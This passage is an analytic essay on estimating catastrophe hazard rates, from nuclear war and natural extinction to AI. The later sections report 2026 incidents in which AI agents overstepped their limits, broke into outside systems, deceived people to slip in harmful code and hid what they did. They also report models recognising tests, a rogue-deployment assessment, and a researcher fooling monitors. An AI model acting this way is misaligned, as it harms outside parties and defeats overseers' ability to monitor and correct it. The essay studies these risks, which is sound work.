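The absence of nuclear war rules out only the highest of these rates. Barrett and his colleagues assume that the warning systems have worked in much the same way since 1975, and calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent war are strong evidence only against rates above 8 per cent a year. The 66 years that Hellman counts lower that limit to 4.4 per cent. Those 66 years without nuclear war are less than twice as likely at a rate of 0.1 per cent a year as at 1 per cent, although the lifetime totals for those rates are 8 and 57 per cent.

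The danger also varied widely around its long-run average. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably carried more than 10 per cent of all the risk in the 66 years, which would make it about 80 times as dangerous as the average month. He uses a constant rate for the future only because nobody knows when the next such month will come.

After Russia invaded Ukraine, *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman, 2022) compared the risk of nuclear war before the invasion to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the fighting to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the yearly risk rises from about 1.2 per cent to about 17 per cent. No one could have predicted that rise from the earlier decades without nuclear war.

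### The natural extinction rate

Humanity has a much longer record of surviving natural dangers, since *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this record to put an upper limit on the combined risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and every other natural cause, including undiscovered ones. If the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes were one in 14,000, humanity would have had only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

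Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite a limit of one in 870,000. This figure comes from applying the one-in-ten standard to the whole genus *Homo*, which is about 2 million years old, so the limit is likely, but not nearly certain, to hold.

This record might mislead us, because only a species that has survived can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors reply that if extinction were very likely, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so quickly, and so would have short histories. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limits by less than a factor of two. It would be severe only if a species could almost never develop science in much less than 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some people in Africa had art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

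The limit covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) repeats a warning from Baum, who worked on the false-alarm model, that the limit does not allow for the fragility of modern civilisation. Hunters living in scattered bands could survive a volcanic eruption that might do far more damage to a world that depends on global trade.

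Humanity's long survival is no evidence that the danger from AI is small, because a new technology has no comparable record. A few safe years rule out only very high yearly rates of disaster, and AI systems that nobody has built yet have no record at all.

Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors think human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but admit that this view relies far more on speculation. They suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. Using Kennedy's lower odds of war, the risk of extinction in 1962 was about one in 3,000, more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes. Spread over Hellman's 66 years, that risk averages only about one in 200,000 a year, well below the cautious limit but above their tightest limit of one in 870,000.

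### Reference classes for AI

Another way to use the past is to find a class of events that the arrival of powerful AI might belong to, and ask how often such events ended badly. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Zach Freitas-Groff, 2023) does this for superhuman AI. Its classes include the arrival of a much more capable species, other threats that people have said could end humanity, earlier inventions, and defective products. Freitas-Groff gives the most weight to the class of new species, because many arguments about AI risk already rely on that comparison. He gives the next most to those other threats, and less to estimates that largely repeat one another.

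Some of these dangers build up each year and others come with a single event, so he reports the risk over ten years, over fifty years and per event. The per-event figure is the chance that superhuman AI ever causes human extinction.

| Reference class | 10 years | 50 years | Per event | 50 years, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, more capable species | 1.64% | 6.69% | 8.91% | 0.524% |
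| Known extinction threats | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.12% | 0.0004% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.6% | 3.9% | not given | 2.8% |
| Defective products | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0.065% |
| Weighted average, all extinction classes | 1.0% | 3.75% | 5.0% | 0.032% |

(All columns except the last use arithmetic means. The final row also includes a class based on current AI systems, which he considers a poor fit.)

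For the known threats, the per-event risk is more than a hundred times the ten-year risk, because most decades pass without a large asteroid impact or a biological war. Once superhuman AI exists, the event has already happened, so Freitas-Groff suggests relying more on the per-event figures if the danger comes early, as in Gan's scenario.

The estimate from the species class depends heavily on judgment. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived. But other great apes are intelligent too, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that they caused. So alongside the 50 per cent figure, he includes 6 per cent, which comes from dividing by the eight species of great ape, and 0.1 per cent, which comes from dividing by 450 species of primate.

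He must also decide how quickly AI would act, since the human-caused extinctions took thousands of years. He gives half the weight to the possibility that AI acts at the pace of a biological species, which would cause almost no extinctions in fifty years. He gives the other half to the possibility that AI does as much computation in those fifty years as humans did over the thousands of years of extinctions.

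The entries are so far apart that the choice of average matters a great deal. For example, the arithmetic mean of 50, 1 and 0.01 per cent is 17 per cent, but the geometric mean of their odds, which Freitas-Groff uses, corresponds to about 1 per cent. For the species class, the arithmetic mean is 6.69 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.524 per cent, nearly thirteen times lower. (A later section of his document gives 8.24 and 0.907 per cent for the same class.) Across all classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75 per cent and the geometric mean is 0.032 per cent, more than a hundred times lower.

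The geometric mean makes sense if every estimate is a rough measurement of the same quantity and may be several times too high or too low. But dividing by 450 instead of eight reflects a different view of which past cases resemble AI. Someone who thinks any of these views could be right should use a weighted arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the weight given to the most alarming comparison. One tiny estimate can lower the geometric mean a lot, and a single zero makes it zero. Freitas-Groff avoids the zero result by replacing each zero with the next-lowest value.

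No invention has ever ended humanity, so the figure for earlier inventions has the same problem as the launch decision in the nuclear model. He again starts from an assumed spread of probabilities, and his rule gives an average chance of 0.5/(n + 1) per invention after n threatening inventions that did not end humanity. Ten such inventions give 4.5 per cent and a hundred give 0.5 per cent, so the estimate depends on how many past inventions one counts as threatening. He calculates that the record rules out with confidence only chances above about 31 per cent per invention.

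His overall range for the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 runs from one in 10,000 to one in six. He also estimates the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control, which is not the same as the probability of losing control. This share averages 16 to 26 per cent across his methods. He thinks the chance of an existential catastrophe, including permanent disempowerment, should lie between the two sets of figures.

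Critics of this approach complain of "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the comparison that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone needs to reach a high or low figure. This helps explain a disagreement, but it does not settle which comparison is right.

### Building a rate for AI

The nuclear method suits AI better than any of these ready-made rates. Suppose AI systems make 100 attempts a year to get around their restrictions, monitoring misses 5 per cent of them, and one missed attempt in 500 leads to an irreversible loss of control. The hazard rate is 100 × 0.05 × 0.002, or 0.01 a year. Companies could estimate the first two numbers by counting the attempts they detect and testing their monitoring with planted cases, but they have no record from which to estimate the third. If it were one in 50, the hazard rate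 would be 0.1 a year, and if it were one in 5,000, the rate would be 0.001.

Such a model can still show which safeguards matter most. Monitoring that missed only 1 per cent of attempts would cut the hazard in this example to a fifth, whatever the last number is. Barrett and his colleagues use their model in the same way, and find that if both countries moved their missile submarines further from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to identify a false alarm and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. That comparison is more reliable than either figure, because many of the same uncertain inputs affect both.

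An AI version would face two further difficulties. The nuclear researchers apply alarm rates from around 1980 to the decades since, assuming the systems have changed little, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. The researchers also treat false alarms as accidents that occur at random. They admit that this may not hold for terrorists, who could time an attack to coincide with a crisis, and a capable AI system might likewise wait until monitoring was weak. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average chance of missing one would then understate the danger.

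The rates from other fields do not apply to AI. Hellman's 1 per cent a year reflects how nuclear-armed governments behave in a crisis, and the natural extinction limit reflects dangers that humans have always faced. If the hazard from AI were also 1 per cent a year, that would be a coincidence. An estimate for AI needs a count of early failures in AI systems as similar as possible to the ones whose danger it is meant to predict.

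## What AI systems themselves have shown so far

AI developers and outside testers have counted some early failures. No AI system has yet caused an irreversible loss of control, so the evidence about today's hazard comes from test results, incidents in which AI agents went beyond their instructions, and developers' and reviewers' judgments of how dangerous current models are.

### From a small test to wide use

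A company may test a model on a thousand requests before releasing it, but the model may then answer billions a day. If none of the thousand requests produces a dangerous answer, the company can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 0.3 per cent of such requests would. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a million requests would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from a small test by measuring each request's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a dangerous answer. A language model's answers are partly random, so a request that it refuses today may succeed on the ten-thousandth attempt. The researchers can sometimes calculate the elicitation probability from the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word, and otherwise they repeat the request many times.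 They then use the survival formula, with requests in place of years, to calculate the chance of at least one dangerous answer.

Much of the risk comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities, and a larger deployment will usually contain worse ones. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

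−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k)

They estimate c and k from the ten riskiest requests in the test and then extend the curve to larger numbers. As an invented example, suppose −ln Q(n) is 16 at 100 requests and halves with every tenfold increase in n:

| Requests | Typical elicitation probability of the riskiest one | Chance of at least one dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 9 million | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 0.9% |
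| 10,000 | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| 100,000 | 13.5% | 60% |

A company that tried each of 1,000 requests once would have a 99 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If it also measured each request's elicitation probability, meaning the chance that the request produces the bad behaviour, it could see how steeply the probabilities rose among the riskiest requests and use that to forecast failures across 100,000 requests.

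The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. When they used 1,000 requests to forecast the chance of at least one specified harmful answer, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests. An error of 20 times hardly matters if the forecast is one in a billion, but if the forecast is 5 per cent, the true chance could be anywhere from 0.25 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

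The researchers also tested forecasts of behaviour closer to a loss of control. They gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant with a certain personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest chance of a misaligned answer were wrong by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points for questions where no instructions in the test sample had pushed that chance above 50 per cent, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. They warn that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

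The method assumes that requests after release are more numerous than those in the test but otherwise similar. Real users change their requests when earlier ones fail, and they find new uses for a model. The model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more often than its researchers realise. If so, testing with more requests would not help much, because the model could still behave differently after release.

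### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has counted actual failures by AI agents. Its *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that it ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent deceived people while trying to get harmful code into a public software project. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm in the real world.

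Ten runs in 122 is 8.2 per cent. If each run carried that chance independently, 30 runs would have a 92 per cent chance of at least one unsanctioned action. But the models differed a great deal:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Chance of at least one in 30 independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 99.9% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 58% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–87% |
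| All seven | 122 | 10 | 92% |

The range in the third row is the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate, given 44 clean runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is nearly as uncertain, because one case in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate from below 0.1 per cent to about 15 per cent.

The runs were also not fully independent. Agents in some later runs found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, and most of the 19 separate actions AISI catalogued came from one sustained effort. If 30 runs all succeeded or failed together, the chance of at least one failure would be 8 per cent instead of 92. The actual chance for this exercise was probably between those two figures.

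None of these figures describes ordinary use. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block harmful cyber activity. It had not told them to leave outside people alone. In some runs, an error in the task description made the agent believe it had to go beyond the task to succeed. But agents also overstepped in runs where they had what they needed to succeed as intended, so the error does not fully explain the behaviour. AISI says it does not know how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It has since tightened its controls, so repeating the exercise would probably produce a different rate.

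### Why the incidents of 2026 do not give a rate

AISI at least knows how many times it ran the exercise. For most other incidents, the number of opportunities for failure is unclear. Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet although their instructions described a simulation without access. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains how it looked for such cases, and its searches give three possible denominators:

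| Transcripts | Number | Breaches found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tests in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Flagged for closer review in the second search | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All those in the second search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The highest rate is more than 2,500 times the lowest, although the breaches are almost the same. The first search missed a set of transcripts in which a model had internet access. The second covered many kinds of training and testing, and most of its transcripts showed no sign of contact with the internet, so they offered hardly any chance of a breach. A useful rate would count only cases where a model could have reached an outside system and had some reason to. Even then, transcripts would be hard to compare because their lengths vary so much. International Business Times' *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI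 Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that the four sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours, far longer than a typical conversation.

Failures are no easier to count, because several agents can take part in one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to do well in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR published an independent investigation in August that covered how the agents behaved, reasoned and collaborated. When agents collaborate, one could reasonably record a single failure or one for each agent that took part. The survival formula applies only to independent events, which favours counting one, but the larger number is more useful for estimating how readily such agents join an attack.

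Reporting has changed too. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes the July disclosures by Anthropic and OpenAI as the first reported cases of AI agents "going rogue". One of Anthropic's four breaches happened in January, but the company found it only in August. A graph of reported cases would therefore show nothing for the first half of the year and a jump in July, even if the true rate had been constant. AISI is now auditing its past tests for similar behaviour, which could add more old cases to the record.

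The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, keeps a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of a risk report. Such entries may be useful to someone following the subject, but a public database that includes them will make a company that publishes more about its risks appear to have more incidents.

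The largest gap in the evidence is how often an incident would lead to a catastrophe. There are six known incidents (the breach at Hugging Face, the one in AISI's exercise, and Anthropic's four), and none led to a loss of control. At 95 per cent confidence, six harmless incidents rule out only a catastrophe rate above 39 per cent per incident. The true rate is surely far lower, but the evidence for that comes almost entirely from what the agents did and could do.

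People disagree about whether these incidents are the right kind of precursor. International Business Times reports that Anthropic found no evidence that its models coordinated with other agents, pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the breaches were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", according to a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The company later backed away from that letter.

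The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems. If they believed they were in a simulation, as they had been told, the breaches are little evidence of what they would do to people they knew to be real. AISI's case is harder to dismiss, because the agents there dealt directly with people, and AISI describes the evidence about what they believed as mixed. It also says that in several cases only human vigilance stopped the agents from succeeding. A sufficiently capable agent that will do almost anything to finish a task could do great damage without wanting power. Still, none of these agents was trying to take lasting control of anything, and a model of the hazard would need a separate estimate of how often agents try to do so.

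### From "very low" to "low"

Developers combine this kind of evidence in their own risk assessments. Anthropic has published a series of them about misaligned behaviour by its models, which makes it possible to compare its judgments over time:

| Published | Main models covered | Anthropic's judgment of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
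| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), the first in the series, focused on actions by a model that could contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic used much the same definition for Opus 4.6 in February. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that models had misbehaved to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, hidden what they had done. The company did not think this raised the risk of serious harm by much. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company raised its risk assessment to "low" in August because of the recent cybersecurity incidents.

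The four judgments have moved upward, but the rise from February to August is partly a correction. At least one of the breaches was already months old when the company raised its estimate, so the earlier models may have been more dangerous than it believed at the time. The trend across the four judgments therefore overstates how quickly the danger grew.

In its review of the February report, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. In January, an early version of the same model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a test, but nobody would know for another half a year. METR's statement about public use was still correct, but anyone who took those weeks as evidence about the model's behaviour in general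 was missing the most relevant case.

"Very low" and "low" also cannot go into the survival formula, which needs a probability and a period. The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, shows roughly how wide a range such words allow. The report claims that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is "very unlikely", and that if it exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. Suppose the first phrase means 1 per cent and the second means 75 per cent. The risk from this route is then at most 0.25 per cent. If the phrases mean 5 and 55 per cent, the limit is 2.25 per cent, nine times as high. The actual risk would be lower in both cases if some misaligned models never attempt anything catastrophic. The report lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and that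 their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they get larger.

### How independent the reviews are

Outside reviewers have broadly agreed with Anthropic's August conclusions. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz summarizes their verdict as doubting the methods but agreeing that the risk is low. Such a review can find gaps in an argument, but it can hardly discover an incident that the company missed.

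METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covers the danger from AI systems that speed up AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The possible crossing may matter more for cumulative risk than the finding of low risk. The hazard in Gan's scenario is also very small when the takeoff begins, at about half a per cent a month, so a correct finding of low risk today is compatible with a very high total a year and a half later.

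Companies also may not fully know how well their own safeguards work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from Anthropic's human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time. This created a risk of misuse rather than misalignment, but the monitoring that Anthropic relies on to catch a misaligned model could fail in the same way. According to International Business Times, Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing for a share offering that this monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour.

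David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes him as saying that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough", but also says that he is not especially worried about existential risk. His resignation is therefore better evidence about how careful the companies are than about the size of the danger.

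### METR's assessment of four companies

For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March, and obtained private information about how the companies use them (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). Its researchers asked whether AI agents could begin a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs without human knowledge or permission.

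METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months.

METR's assessment separates the stages of a possible loss of control. On ability, METR found that agents could complete some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. On motive, it found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

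METR also tested the safeguards by having one of its researchers spend several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes. Current models do their hard thinking in readable text that monitors can check, so METR thinks it would be very hard for them to evade the monitors this way. That protection would weaken if future models were built so that they could reason at length without writing anything down.

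The report does not provide a hazard rate because, as the AI Futures Project points out, it gives no probabilities. It does give reason to think the rate was low in early 2026, since the agents could not yet have kept control of anything large. It also gives reason to expect the rate to rise, but leaves open how steeply.

### Adding up models and companies

A low risk from each model can still amount to a considerable risk from all of them. Suppose four companies each release six important models a year, and each model has some small chance of causing a catastrophe before its replacement arrives. (The numbers are invented, and the chances are independent.)

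| Risk from each model | One company for a year (6 models) | Four companies for a year (24 models) | Four companies for three years (72 models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.4% | 7.0% |
| 0.5% | 3.0% | 11.3% | 30.3% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 21.4% | 51.5% |

A reviewer could sincerely describe each model in the middle row as low-risk, and the industry would still have nearly a one-in-three chance of catastrophe within three years. A company that assesses only its own latest model has no reason to notice this combined risk.

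Three assessments by Anthropic cover different sets of its models, and none covers the whole industry. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the pilot was about two models but claimed to apply to later ones within certain limits. Anthropic's February argument about automated research covered Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model, according to a separate METR review. The August report covers the company's models together, including Model 2, which Anthropic has no plans to release.

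Counting releases would leave out Model 2, even though a model can do damage inside a company without reaching a customer, and all of the incidents described above took place during testing. The need to cover unreleased models is one reason to prefer METR's approach of assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing each model on the day of its release. Regular assessments would also give results in company-months, the same unit as the proposed limit of 1 per cent a month, and these could be added up without deciding which models count as new.

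The table would overstate the total risk if the models share the same flaws. Multiplying yearly chances overstates it in the same way when the yearly rate is unknown. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the training methods every company uses contain the same hidden flaw, and that each model has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, but only if the flaw is present. Each model still carries a 0.5 per cent risk, but the total for 72 models is 5 per cent, rather than the 30.3 per cent it would be if their risks were independent.

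Errors can also pass from one model to the next. According to International Business Times, Anthropic warned in its October filing that misaligned behaviour by models working inside the company could undermine safety research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. A fault in one model would then raise the risk from later ones, and a reviewer who assumed that each new model's training was sound would underestimate the total risk.
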